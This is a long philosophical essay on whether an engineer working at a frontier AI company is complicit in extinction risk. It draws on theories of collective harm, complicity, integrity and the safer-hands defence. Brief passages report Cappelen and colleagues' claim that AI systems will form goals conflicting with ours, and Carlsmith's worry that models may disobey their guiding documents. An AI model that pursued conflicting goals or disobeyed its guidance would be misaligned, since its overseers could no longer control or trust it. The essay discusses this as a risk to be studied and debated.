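This alone probably doesn't excuse her. Wieland (2021), in *Participation and Degrees*, adapts a story about thousands of people on a cliff above a town. Someone whose sunlight is blocked by a boulder offers them money to help push it. They know that if enough of them push, it will fall and kill the townspeople. None of them wants those deaths, and some may not even care whether the boulder moves as long as they get paid. Wieland thinks it is enough that they take part knowingly. Lawson (2013) similarly extends Kutz's principle to people who knowingly participate in a collective harm.

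A second difficulty is that the race will probably kill nobody, despite the risk. But Kutz's principle covers wrongs as well as harms, and a drunk driver does wrong even if everyone gets home safely. If it is wrong to expose eight billion people to this risk without their consent, Mira is already taking part in a wrong, but if the benefits justify the risk, she isn't. The principle doesn't settle which of these is true, because it only determines who shares in a wrong once we have found one.

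Wieland thinks the reason not to join a group is stronger when the group is more likely to cause harm. His example is a party during the Covid pandemic, which will spread the virus and overwhelm the hospitals if too many people go. You won't fall seriously ill yourself, and you would enjoy it. He compares his view with two others:

| How many other people are going | Expected value | Nefsky on helping | Wieland on participation |
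|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly enough to overwhelm the hospitals | Go and enjoy yourself | No reason to stay home | Strong reason to stay home |
| Perhaps enough | Depends on your chance of tipping the outcome | A reason to stay home | Moderate reason to stay home |
| Certainly too few | Go and enjoy yourself | No reason to stay home | No reason to stay home |

If Mira became certain that the race would kill everyone whatever she did, she would have no reason to leave on the first two theories, but the strongest possible reason on Wieland's. But his scale needs to include how bad the harm is as well as how likely. Otherwise, a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would give her less reason to leave than a 50 percent chance of breaking somebody's arm.

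Wieland explains the strong reason by saying that someone who knowingly joins a group that will do harm displays indifference to the victims. He admits he has no further argument for why displaying indifference is wrong if it has no effect.

### What is Mira's part for?

Nefsky thinks theories like these don't address the real problem, which is to explain how the victim's pain gives each of the thousand torturers a reason to stop. Suppose one torturer is paid fifty dollars and turns the dial only after learning that it will make no difference. Kutz would say she is doing her part in torturing the victim. But a person's part in a project is normally something the project needs, and her turn of the dial isn't needed. Nefsky calls this the superfluity problem.

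Kutz sometimes allows that people can do their part without being useful, for instance by expressing group membership or following group norms, as when an IBM employee wears a dark suit. Nefsky replies that you could then take part in rescuing Parfit's thirsty men by wearing a T-shirt that supports the rescue, while keeping your water. On a good theory, you should pour the water, because pouring it relieves the men if enough people do it. In her later paper, Nefsky calls this the disconnect problem.

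The superfluity problem is less serious for Mira than for the torturer. The torturer has no role apart from turning the dial, so if the turn is useless, it's unclear what she is contributing. Mira has a contract and a manager who gives her tasks, so her part is clear even if the company would have finished on the same day without her.

The disconnect problem is harder to avoid. Suppose Mira resigns but continues the same research at home and publishes it for free, and her old team uses it. She has left the company's project, but everyone would still be safer if enough people stopped doing the kind of work she does. A reason not to be a member of the company doesn't give her a reason to stop that work.

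One could say she still participates because her research makes the models more capable. Wieland and van Oeveren proposed a similar definition, on which you participate in a harmful group if you add to the quantity through which it does harm. Nefsky tests it with a story about the film spy Austin Powers, who can't swim. His enemies are opening the locks of a canal to drown him, and you jump in to rescue him. Your body raises the water by too little to affect anyone. By this definition you have joined his attackers, and that counts against jumping in, even if saving him matters more. That is hard to believe. You also know you are raising the water, yet you aren't showing indifference to Powers.

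Nefsky concludes that adding to a harmful quantity seems wrong only because we assume it helps cause the harm. So we first have to show that an act isn't superfluous, as her own account of helping tries to do. Considerations such as complicity and fairness can then add to the case against it. This approach would suit Mira's situation as long as the companies could still stop. Kutz's theory better suits closed cases, in which the harm is already inevitable.

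### Leaving it to others

The philosopher Garrett Cullity appeals to fairness instead. He thinks that if a group has an obligation and some of its members are making sacrifices to meet it, it is unfair for the rest not to contribute, even if one more person would make no difference. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 staff have given up well-paid jobs to slow the race. Mira, who keeps her salary, is free-riding, because she benefits from whatever safety they have achieved without sharing the sacrifice.

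Jonathan Glover thought fairness mattered in some cases like this but not in others. If eight people need to get a car up a hill and two of them stand and watch, the other six have to push harder. But nobody has to vote harder because you stay at home. Nefsky thinks this misses Cullity's point, which is about pulling your weight, and offers a different objection. She imagines a man called Small, who has the muscles of a two-year-old. Even if he pushes with all his strength, the car goes no faster and the others' work gets no easier. It would be odd to call this his fair share of the work, although fairness might require him to help in some other, useful way. Likewise, if Mira's resignation would do nothing to slow the race, fairness might require her to support the people who left, but not to resign. If their complaint were only that she was now richer than they were, she could answer it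 by burning her savings.

Nefsky agrees that if everyone were as weak as Small, and thousands of them could move the car together, each would then have a reason to push. But she thinks this is because each push would help, in her sense, so the argument from fairness depends on the argument about helping.

Cullity accepts another limit on his argument. If nobody is holding back, nobody is taking advantage of anyone, so the argument doesn't apply. It therefore gives an engineer no reason to leave until others have left.

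### Kant and the company's good name

Immanuel Kant judged acts by the principles behind them rather than by their results, so his ethics might rule out taking part even when it changes nothing. His best-known test asks whether you could will that everyone acted on your principle. Nefsky doubts that this test rules out keeping a pint of water from the thirsty men, because someone who did so would lose nothing if everyone else did the same. A principle of never helping people in need does fail the test, but keeping the pint counts as refusing to help only if the pint would have helped.

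Mira should find the test harder to pass. If all 10,000 staff work on frontier AI whenever their departure would change nothing, they add 5 percentage points to the chance that she dies, and she can't easily will that if she wants to live. Budolfson objects that following such tests can lead to terrible choices. In a stampede it would be best if everyone stopped, but someone who stops alone gets trampled and saves nobody. We could avoid this by testing a more specific principle, such as "keep running when stopping would kill me and help no one", but then Mira could write her own excuse into her principle too.

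Garrath Williams (2018), in *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms*, takes a different approach to Kant. He thinks that when we act, we join others in upholding a way of living together, and that we can lend it moral support without changing any outcome. He draws on Tamar Schapiro's discussion of Kant's claim that you must not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door and asks whether his victim is at home. Schapiro answers that honesty is a way of dealing in good faith with people who do the same, so telling this man the truth follows the rule but betrays its point. Doing your job can go wrong in a similar way. In a decent organisation it supports a worthwhile purpose, but if others betray that purpose, the same work may support something bad.

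Williams writes mainly about climate change, where he thinks people in rich countries can't avoid complicity. He concedes that this view could turn into hand-wringing, but thinks that admitting complicity is a first step towards changing things. Mira, by contrast, can avoid complicity in her company's work by resigning. It is also unclear what "moral support" means. Her support makes a difference after all if her presence makes the company look respectable and so encourages others to join. If it encourages nobody, it is hard to see why it matters more than wearing the T-shirt.

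### Skin cream and avocados

Budolfson thinks none of these approaches explains enough. He proposes that the reason against an act depends on how essential the harm is to it, measured by how much would have to change for the act to succeed without the harm.

Budolfson imagines two skin creams. The makers of the first can get one ingredient only by painfully killing innocent people, and one victim provides enough for about 100,000 bottles. The second contains nothing sinister, but its suppliers and the oil companies behind them commit so many abuses that each bottle involves just as much harm. Suppose that buying a bottle of either makes no difference to anyone's suffering. Most people would still say you should buy the second. Better regulation could end the abuses behind it without changing the cream, whereas nobody can make the first cream without killing. He says the same about avocados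 from a supply chain that violent criminals control. There may be some reason not to buy them, but growing avocados doesn't require criminals.

Whether Mira's work resembles the first cream or the avocados depends on why the race is dangerous. If the main problem is that companies skimp on testing, a law could fix that without changing her job much. If nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe at any speed, the danger is essential to building it now, though that could change. Budolfson thinks there was once a strong reason not to use medical knowledge from Nazi experiments on human beings, because nobody in 1942 could have gained it by other means. He thinks the reason is no longer strong, because researchers today could easily get it ethically. As safety research advanced, Mira's reason to avoid frontier work would weaken in the same way.

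This seems to excuse the wrong people. Engineers would have less reason to leave a company that could easily make its models safe but doesn't bother than one that was trying and failing. Budolfson can partly avoid this result, because he also considers the producer's business plan. If a company plans to win by cutting its tests short, the danger is more essential to its models, even though it could have chosen another plan.

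His proposal does better than Kutz's on the disconnect problem. If the danger is essential to the research, Mira has a reason not to do it at home either. But the proposal doesn't explain how the interests of the people at risk give her that reason when her work can't affect them. It relies on our reaction to the skin cream, which may be about associating ourselves with a killing rather than preventing one.

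### Clean hands

A critic could say that all these theories are about Mira's conscience. If her resignation would save nobody, it would only spare her from guilt while eight billion people remained in just as much danger. Nefsky raises a version of this worry about Kutz. If Mira leaves because she doesn't want to be accountable for a catastrophe, her reason concerns herself rather than the victims.

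Wieland discusses a version of the cliff story in which the man who wants his sunlight has a backup plan. If too few people help, he will send them away unpaid and push the boulder over himself, so the people below will die either way. Wieland leaves open whether the helpers have a reason to refuse. But he denies that his view is only about keeping one's own hands clean, because it might also give people a reason to stop others from pushing, and because belonging to the group is bad only because of what the group does to the town.

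A reason can mention the agent without being selfish. If you promise to visit a friend in hospital, your reason to go is that *you* promised, and a stranger can't keep the promise for you. But you owe the visit to your friend, so the reason isn't selfish. In the same way, Mira might owe it to the people the race endangers not to be one of the people endangering them. They could reasonably resent her for joining in, even if they knew the company didn't need her.

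The charge is fairer against someone who keeps her hands clean at other people's expense. If Mira's resignation made the catastrophe more likely and she left anyway to avoid being involved, she would be putting her innocence before other people's lives. Wieland accepts that other reasons can outweigh the reason not to participate, for example if someone needs the boulder money to save ten other people. The weaker the competing reason, the more participation matters. Fifty dollars seems a very poor reason to turn a torturer's dial, even if the turn changes nothing, but Mira's salary may support her family.

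The reply to the charge also implies that she should do more than resign. If she is concerned for the people in danger, that concern doesn't end when she leaves, and she still has reason to warn them or to persuade her former colleagues to stop.

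## Do role, knowledge and purpose change how complicit a researcher is?

Kutz's principle covers the company's accountant as well as Mira, since both go to work to do their part in what the company does. Few people would blame them equally, though. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) offer a way to grade how complicit such people are. The book draws on emergency medicine in war zones, where helping the victims can mean helping the people who hurt them.

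The 2017 précis of the book defines "complicity" more narrowly than most people do, as making a secondary contribution, actual or potential, to a wrong that somebody else commits. People who commit a wrong together are co-principals, and each is fully responsible for it. A getaway driver is therefore worse than complicit, because driving the car is part of the robbery. Someone who merely forgives the robbers afterwards may not be complicit at all, because forgiving them contributes nothing to a robbery that is already over.

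Lepora and Goodin think that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough to make someone complicit, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's intentions or act jointly with them. This connects Mira to her company's rivals, which Kutz's theory had trouble doing. She isn't building anything with them, but she can still contribute to what they do, for instance if they hurry because of her team's results.

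### Four factors

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, prints their formula for how blameworthy an act of complicity is:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB stands for complicit blameworthiness. BF, the badness factor, is how bad the main wrong is, whoever is to blame for it. Lepora and Goodin illustrate the difference between badness and blame with Sam, who threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does the worse thing, but he acts under duress, so Sam is more to blame. Mira's chief executive might sincerely and excusably believe that the company's models are safe. That could reduce the executive's blame, but it wouldn't reduce Mira's, because she thinks the models are dangerous.

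The responsibility factor (RF) depends on whether you acted voluntarily, knew you were contributing, and knew that what you were contributing to was wrong. If any of these conditions is missing, RF is zero and so is the blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but not blameworthy. Mira's salary may make it hard for her to leave, but she isn't being coerced into staying.

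The contribution factor (CF) covers how central your contribution was, how close it was to the harm, whether you could reverse it, when you made it, and how much you helped make the plan or adapted your work to it. A contribution is essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation. It is potentially essential if only some of the ways the wrong might happen require it. A back-up assassin's contribution is potentially essential because the first assassin might miss.

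This limits the inefficacy argument. If an equally good engineer is waiting to take Mira's job, her work isn't essential, but it is still potentially essential if the company might one day run short of people. So even if she is right that leaving would change nothing, that lowers only one part of one factor in how complicit she is.

SP stands for shared purpose. Someone who approves of the wrong and wants the wrongdoer to succeed is more to blame than someone who contributes without approving. But you can be blameworthy without sharing the purpose, because the first half of the formula doesn't include SP.

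### An engineer, a safety researcher, an accountant and an academic

Suppose that Mira's company does wrong by exposing eight billion people to a risk of extinction without their consent. Everyone who contributes to this contributes to the same wrong, so badness can't explain any difference between them. We can set it at 100. Let responsibility and contribution run from 0 to 1, and shared purpose from 0 to 10. The scores below are invented to show how the formula works:

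| Person | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira, who trains models | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 41 |
| A safety researcher at the company | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| An accountant at the company | 0.5 | 0.02 | 4 | 3 |
| An academic whose published method the company uses | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Mira comes first because of her contribution. She works directly on the dangerous system and knows the risks. She is arguably even a co-principal. The book's summary classes consultants who install a tracking database for an oppressive regime as co-principals, but an engineer who helps build an oppressive system under threat of dismissal as only complicit. Mira falls somewhere between them. The table lists her as complicit because she goes along with a plan that others made and she dreads.

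The safety researcher knows as much as Mira and is just as free to leave, so nearly all of the difference in their complicity comes from contribution. The safety researcher's 0.1 is the most disputed number in the table.

The accountant has read less about the risks, and another accountant could do his work. But he badly wants his company to reach superintelligence first, whatever the danger, and two of his three points come from that. If he did the same work without caring who won, he would score 1.

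The academic made the largest contribution of the four, since every new model uses her method and she can't take it back. Her score is zero because she published it years ago, when she had no way of knowing what the company would do with it. Being an academic doesn't in itself lower her score. If she published an improved version today, knowing exactly how the company would use it, her responsibility would rise to 1 and her score to 60, well above Mira's.

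The formula works less well if we take its arithmetic seriously. In a staff of 10,000, we might think each person's contribution is a thousand times smaller than the table assumes. Mira's score would then fall to about 1.04 and the accountant's to about 2. It is hard to believe an enthusiastic accountant is about twice as blameworthy as a reluctant engineer who builds the system. This happens because shared purpose is added separately, so when contributions are tiny, the score depends almost entirely on attitude. Shared purpose also isn't multiplied by badness, so unless the SP score already includes badness, cheering on a massacre would add no more blame than cheering on a shoplifter.

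In words, Lepora and Goodin say only that blameworthiness is a function of the four factors. This looser claim avoids both problems and seems to be all Mira needs. She can ask which factor an excuse affects, and whether it reduces that factor to zero or only lowers it.

### Does safety work make the danger easier to sell?

The safety researcher may object that she shouldn't be in the table, because she is trying to prevent the harm. Some critics think she contributes more to the harm than she realises. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that techniques for inspecting and controlling models also help companies turn those models into products. He adds that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers. Managers can also move safety staff onto commercial work they didn't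 join to do.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is a well-known case of the first problem. Researchers generally regard it as a safety technique because it makes models easier to control, but it also made them much more useful. 80,000 Hours accepts that it arguably sped up the whole field, but still guesses that a lot of this kind of research reduces risk overall, while admitting that people disagree sharply about which research does.

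Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, have a more general argument. Imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will make her next few moves safer, but it will also let her climb higher, so she will fall further. You shouldn't give it to her. They think safety measures for AI may be like the chalk, and they give the argument four premises:

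1. AI will at some point suffer a serious safety failure, which they define as one that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to turn out.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

An example shows how demanding this is. Suppose that without a certain safety measure, the first failure would kill 10,000 people and frighten everyone into stopping. With the measure, the company would carry on and risk a later failure that would kill a million. If the measure has no chance of preventing the later failure, 990,000 more people die because of it. To be worth having, it would need a more than 99 percent chance of preventing the later failure altogether. If that failure would kill only 20,000 people,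 a chance of just over 50 percent would be enough.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt the optimist's reply that safety may improve faster than the danger grows, because safety requires precision and harm doesn't. Hitting a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting a dartboard with ten times its area, whereas great power used at random will do plenty of damage. Fallible people also have to design and apply safety measures. Using AI to make AI safe wouldn't necessarily help, because even if its power to protect and its power to harm stayed about equal, harm would sometimes be ahead. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both getting stronger, where Luthor needs to be ahead only once. In a separate exchange with their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours.

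Mira doesn't have to accept the first premise, at least for extinction, because she thinks the race adds only 5 percentage points to the risk. But a failure that kills 10,000 people could be far more likely than that.

The second premise is easier to attack. Cappelen and colleagues themselves describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but you should still save the village because fewer people will die in total. So the argument works only if the early failure would have made the later ones less likely or less deadly. Cappelen and colleagues reply that in the case of AI it might, and that preventing small accidents could also make the worst one happen sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts more money. This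 is close to Ellen's complaint about companies that look serious about safety, and it is a factual claim about investors and politicians that nobody can settle by reasoning alone.

A LessWrong post objects that the paper overlooks the main safety measure some people propose, which is to stop. That seems right, and it suggests a way to sort the safety researcher's possible jobs. If she makes a model reliable enough to sell, she helps the company keep going, like someone handing chalk to climbers. If she tests whether a model is too dangerous to release, she may give the company a reason to stop, provided that it would listen. Cappelen and colleagues mention another possibility, handles fixed to the rock, which make the climb easier but also give a falling climber something to grab. A reliable way to shut down a model that has gone wrong could be like those handles.

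Her contribution score might therefore be near zero, or it might be 0.5, which would put her above Mira. The formula has no negative scores for reducing a danger. Lepora and Goodin deal with good effects separately, because they think it can be right to contribute to a wrong if that is the only way to achieve a greater good. For example, an aid worker may have to supply a warlord to keep other people from starving. They say she still contributes to wrongdoing, even if her intentions are good. On their view, a safety researcher who prevents far more harm than she enables should stay in her job, but she shouldn't say that the company's conduct has nothing to do with her.

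### Which jobs should a worried person avoid?

People deciding whether to apply for these jobs often consult 80,000 Hours. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024) recommends avoiding most of these jobs, including research and engineering to make models more powerful, as well as product, marketing, communications, fundraising, sales, human resources and operations. 80,000 Hours argues that such work mainly helps the company succeed and brings forward AI that could transform the world, which leaves less time to make it safe. It makes an exception for people who trust the company's leaders and structure enough to feel "awesome" about the company being a force for good.

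By this standard, the accountant is in the same position as Mira, although the formula puts them far apart. These results don't conflict, because someone choosing a career wants to know whether a job does more harm than good, not how much blame it carries. A job that does only a little harm can still be worth avoiding if it does no good to offset it.

80,000 Hours favours jobs in safety research, governance, policies for releasing models, and information security, including preventing model theft. It thinks security work is probably useful however irresponsible the company is, but communications work definitely isn't. It also says that fine-tuning a finished model and building applications generally speed up AI development less than training a larger model does. That last claim has held up poorly, because the month after the update OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its skill at reasoning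 to reinforcement learning done after the initial training.

80,000 Hours has gone further than its 2015 apology, and now thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor. It also sees a strong common-sense case for not doing work you think is harmful, even if somebody else will do it.

80,000 Hours' job board seems to have become stricter too. When Ellen complained that it advertised ordinary engineering posts at AI companies, Benjamin, a staff member, defended the listings by saying that even roles outside safety could be the best step for some readers. By August 2026, the only Anthropic and Google DeepMind roles on the board were in safety, policy and security. Ellen would presumably still object to those. A footnote to the advice discloses that a co-founder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

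### Not knowing and not looking

For Lepora and Goodin, an engineer who has never thought about any of this can still be responsible, unlike the academic, because the knowledge they require is what you knew or "could and should have known". You can't be at fault for missing something that nobody could have found out, but you should have spent the time and effort to discover some of the things you could have.

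How much effort a researcher should make to learn about the risks presumably depends on the stakes. Suppose Mira has a colleague in the same job who has never read about them. On one of the earlier estimates, his leaving would save 5,800 lives in expectation, even after allowing for a replacement. If there is a 1 percent chance that a few evenings of reading would persuade him to leave, that reading would save 58 lives in expectation, and it is hard to think of a good reason to skip it. The warnings are also easy to find, since the heads of several AI companies have issued them. If he has avoided reading them because he suspects they would give him reason to leave, his ignorance seems worse than negligent.

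A researcher who has read the arguments and concluded that the risk is tiny is in a different position. He may be wrong, but experts disagree, so it would be harsh to say he should have known the answer. He should at least know that many informed people think the danger is serious, and being unsure whether something is dangerous doesn't excuse exposing other people to it.

People can know about the risk without thinking much about it. In a reply to a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Søren Elverlin described meeting an Anthropic developer at a party. The developer put the chance of doom at 50 percent, said he was working on making models more capable, and did not seem to have thought much about safety. This is a single anecdote, but the developer Elverlin describes could not plead ignorance of the risk.

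### Should anyone condemn them?

That post, Eevee's *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), argued that outsiders rarely know someone's reasons for taking a job and shouldn't offer unsolicited criticism. "EAs" are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the post was about those doing safety work at AI companies. Many readers disagreed. Larks pointed out that you would tell a friend not to drive drunk whether or not he wanted your opinion. levin thought that criticism gives people information they need, including that others think their work is harmful. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, criticism can increase a person's responsibility, because after hearing it they can no longer say they had no way of knowing.

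By 2025 the criticism had become much sharper. That April, in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) told everyone at the frontier companies to wake up and quit, including those who do safety work. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI. She argued that one new recruit can't influence a company of a thousand people in a race, and that the company will influence the recruit. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that this was overstated and probably harmful. Her claim didn't match his impression of the people he knew, and he thought working at an AI company could give someone the expertise and standing to warn the public. A reader called Jason took no side on whether people should quit, but suspected that nearly everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, and they can't all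 be right.

When Jason asked what would happen if all the effective altruists left, Elmore said almost nothing would change at the companies. She shares this first premise with the inefficacy argument but reaches the opposite conclusion. If safety staff have no good effect on their employers, no benefit there offsets the harm she thinks they do elsewhere. Her main complaint is that people keep quiet about the danger because of confidentiality agreements, because they might want a job at one of these companies, or because their friends have one. This is a claim about effects, and so is Cotton-Barratt's objection to it. He thinks political caution silences people who want government jobs more than it silences those who deal with AI companies.

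In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, despite thinking that companies like it might destroy humanity's future. Elmore called him a "sellout". *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an introduction to an interview with her, describes how the interviewer had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith until her comment made him wonder if he was being too forgiving. In a 2026 conversation with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she said that Carlsmith had listed the reasons not to go and then gone anyway, and that she couldn't stand to see people congratulate him for it.

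She is right that candour isn't a defence, because someone who sets out the risks in detail before taking the job has shown that they knew about them. But "sellout" also implies that the person acted for money or status, and outsiders are badly placed to know that. Larks had already suggested in 2023 that it was fairer to see most of these people as disagreeing about strategy. If so, it is more useful to ask whether their strategy is any good, since a sincere person with a bad strategy could do as much damage as a greedy one.

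Elmore has also called the average effective altruist "complicit in the safetywashing" of OpenAI and Anthropic. On Lepora and Goodin's account, that depends on whether the altruist's approval has any effect. Somebody who privately thinks well of a friend at Anthropic contributes nothing. Their approval does contribute if the friend would have left without it, or if it makes recruiting easier for the company.

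Elmore's *Holly's basilisk* (2026) imagines AI company staff on trial after a disaster that humanity survives. She expects them to plead that "the counterfactual made me do it", and compares this to the Nuremberg defendants' plea that they were only following orders. The two pleas are less alike than she suggests. Defendants who say they were following orders are denying responsibility, on the grounds that they had no choice, while those who say others would have done it anyway are denying that their contribution made a difference. A court could reject the first plea and still have to consider the second. The Nuremberg defendants had also served a regime that killed people deliberately, whereas most AI engineers hope that nobody will die, so reckless endangerment, a charge Elmore also mentions, fits the engineers better.

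Even if someone deserves blame, expressing it may not help. Harsh criticism might put people off joining, or it might make those who have already joined trust only each other. Liron Shapira, who hosts the show and supports PauseAI US, pushed back when Elmore speculated about people's hidden motives. He suggested that a worried person set conditions before accepting a job, such as the freedom to say on their public profile that they work at Anthropic and that somebody should stop it. As far as he knew, no AI company had ever agreed to this. Such a statement would at least make it harder for the company to use the employee's presence as evidence that its work is safe.

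## Is the work justified if someone less careful would do it instead?

Instead of claiming that her work makes no difference, Mira could claim that it makes things better. She could argue that if she leaves, her company will hire Max, an equally able engineer who finds talk of extinction silly, and everyone will be in more danger. People often combine this safer-hands defence with the inefficacy argument, but the two conflict. If Max would do exactly what Mira does, her staying adds no harm, but it doesn't protect anyone either. The safer-hands defence is also more ambitious, because it is meant to show that she has a moral reason to stay.

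### George and the keener chemist

In a 1973 example by Bernard Williams, a chemist named George is in the position Mira claims to be in. He has just finished his doctorate, his health is poor, and his wife's job supports the family but puts a strain on them and their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will continue its work regardless. If George refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples, who will probably push the research along faster.

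George does make a difference by taking the job, because his more zealous rival would do the research faster. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness they produce, seem bound to tell him to accept, especially as his family would be better off. Williams thought they would find this answer obvious, but he thought it was wrong.

Williams's objection is about integrity, roughly the connection between what people do and the commitments they have built their lives around. Utilitarians treat George's opposition to these weapons as one consideration among many, which the rest can outweigh. Williams found it absurd to expect someone to step aside from a commitment that deep because other people's plans have turned the utilitarian calculation against it. He also thought utilitarians could make no sense of the idea that we are specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what others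 will do if we don't.

A natural objection is that George is being self-indulgent, because refusing the job keeps his hands clean but means the world gets nerve gas sooner. Williams replied that this charge works only on someone who already sees such reluctance as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other unpleasant things. George's reluctance expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and calling it squeamish doesn't show that the belief is false.

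That is fair, but it doesn't show that the belief is true. Williams also accepted that integrity can be outweighed. In his companion case, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots the other. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, though he denied that this was obvious. The number of lives at stake makes Mira's case more like Jim's than George's. But Jim knows nineteen people will live if he accepts, and the captives are begging him to. Mira can only guess whether her presence protects anyone, and the people she says she is protecting haven't asked her to.

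The answer also depends heavily on what she is committed to. If her central commitment is never to make dangerous AI, doing the job violates her integrity. But leaving might violate her integrity instead if she is committed above all to humanity's survival and really is safer than Max.

### What else follows from taking the job

In a 1975 reply to Williams, Jonathan Glover raises the objection that MacAskill later faced, that "someone else will do it" would excuse a hit man too. The paper appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* ("It makes no difference whether I do this or not") (Glover 2003).

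Like Parfit, Glover rejects the claim that a contribution can be too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The following week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. The villagers lose just as much food, but each bandit believes he has done no villager noticeable harm. Glover would count each stolen bean as a hundredth of a noticeable harm. This helps Mira as well as her critics, because if tiny harms count, so do the tiny benefits of being slightly more careful than Max.

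Glover recommends judging the "someone else will do it" argument by all the consequences of each choice. A conscientious chemist who refuses a weapons job can look for more useful research, whereas the other applicants probably don't choose their work by how useful it is. His refusal on principle may also slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues. If he takes the job, he can still campaign against such work, but he will look like a hypocrite.

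Glover also considers a chemist who accepts the post intending to work as slowly as he can without getting sacked. He has to deceive his employer every day, and Glover doubts that he could keep the dishonesty out of the rest of his life. The chemist might come to feel disgusted with himself, and Glover thinks people need some self-respect to behave well at all.

These effects don't always favour refusing. Glover admits that an obscure chemist with a large family and no other prospects, much like George, might do more good by taking the job.

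Even then, some people would refuse. Glover names their principle after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come to dominate the world, but not with his help. Glover admires people who live like this but distrusts the principle. If Jim said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover thinks we would see a fine trait that had too strong a hold on him. If Jim said he had read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and must protect his integrity even though nineteen people would die, Glover would remind him of a story in *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel tries to pull a wicked old woman out of a burning lake with an onion, the only thing she ever gave to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

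A resignation in September 2026 shows how large Glover's side effects can be. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic because he thought both companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders also agreed and promised a bill to pause AI development, though he had already been calling for regulation. Very few resignations get this much attention, so Mira can't count on it. Still, probably fewer people would have read the same warning from someone who had turned the job down three years earlier. Working at a lab first may therefore make a warning more effective, but the work done in the meantime still counts against taking the job.

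### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith gives the most detailed defence by someone who shares Mira's fears. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, from November 2025, he puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future at 10% or more. He thinks Anthropic might play an important part in that, and that everyone who works there should face this possibility. He also believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build it is that someone else may do so anyway.

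He still judges that the good Anthropic does outweighs what it adds to the race. A frontier company can study the most capable models and publish what it finds, show other firms how to test for danger, and support regulation with unusual credibility. He feels worse about today's industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds in a footnote that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. That could change the answer, since many of them might be doing safety research elsewhere.

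Carlsmith doesn't think his decision depends on this judgement, because someone can do good inside a company that does harm. But he adds in another footnote that, to a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. Their particular work can outweigh this effect if it pushes the other way, but they have to check that it does and allow for their own bias.

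Suppose a safety researcher strengthens her company a quarter as much as Mira does, by helping it recruit and win customers' trust. By Mira's numbers, that amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. Her research has to lower the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 800,000 to do good overall. This seems achievable if the whole industry might use her methods, but much less so if she refines a chatbot's refusals.

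Carlsmith helps write the document that describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, should think and behave. He raises the serious concern that most of the extinction risk may come from models that disobey such documents, in which case a better document won't help much. He still thinks the work is worth trying, partly because some models might cause a disaster while obeying their instructions, and partly because his background suits him to the job.

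### When the consequences aren't enough

Carlsmith accepts that an act can have good consequences and still be wrong, so he might have a duty to refuse even a job that does good. He doesn't settle this, and relies instead on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows who do safety work at AI companies are right to be there.

The most obvious such duty is probably the duty not to expose people to a deadly risk without their consent. But it matters whether someone is creating a risk or reducing one that people already face. Firefighters sometimes burn a strip of forest in the path of a wildfire. They light a dangerous fire on land that isn't theirs, but few people would say they do wrong, because the main fire can't cross burnt ground. A safety researcher who makes an existing model less dangerous is even easier to defend, because she reduces the existing risk without creating a new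 one.

A company that trains a new frontier model because a rival would otherwise do it first has a weaker defense than George. George at least keeps the keener chemist out of one laboratory by filling the only vacancy. The company doesn't keep its rival out of the race, because the new model doesn't use up anything the rival needs to train its own.

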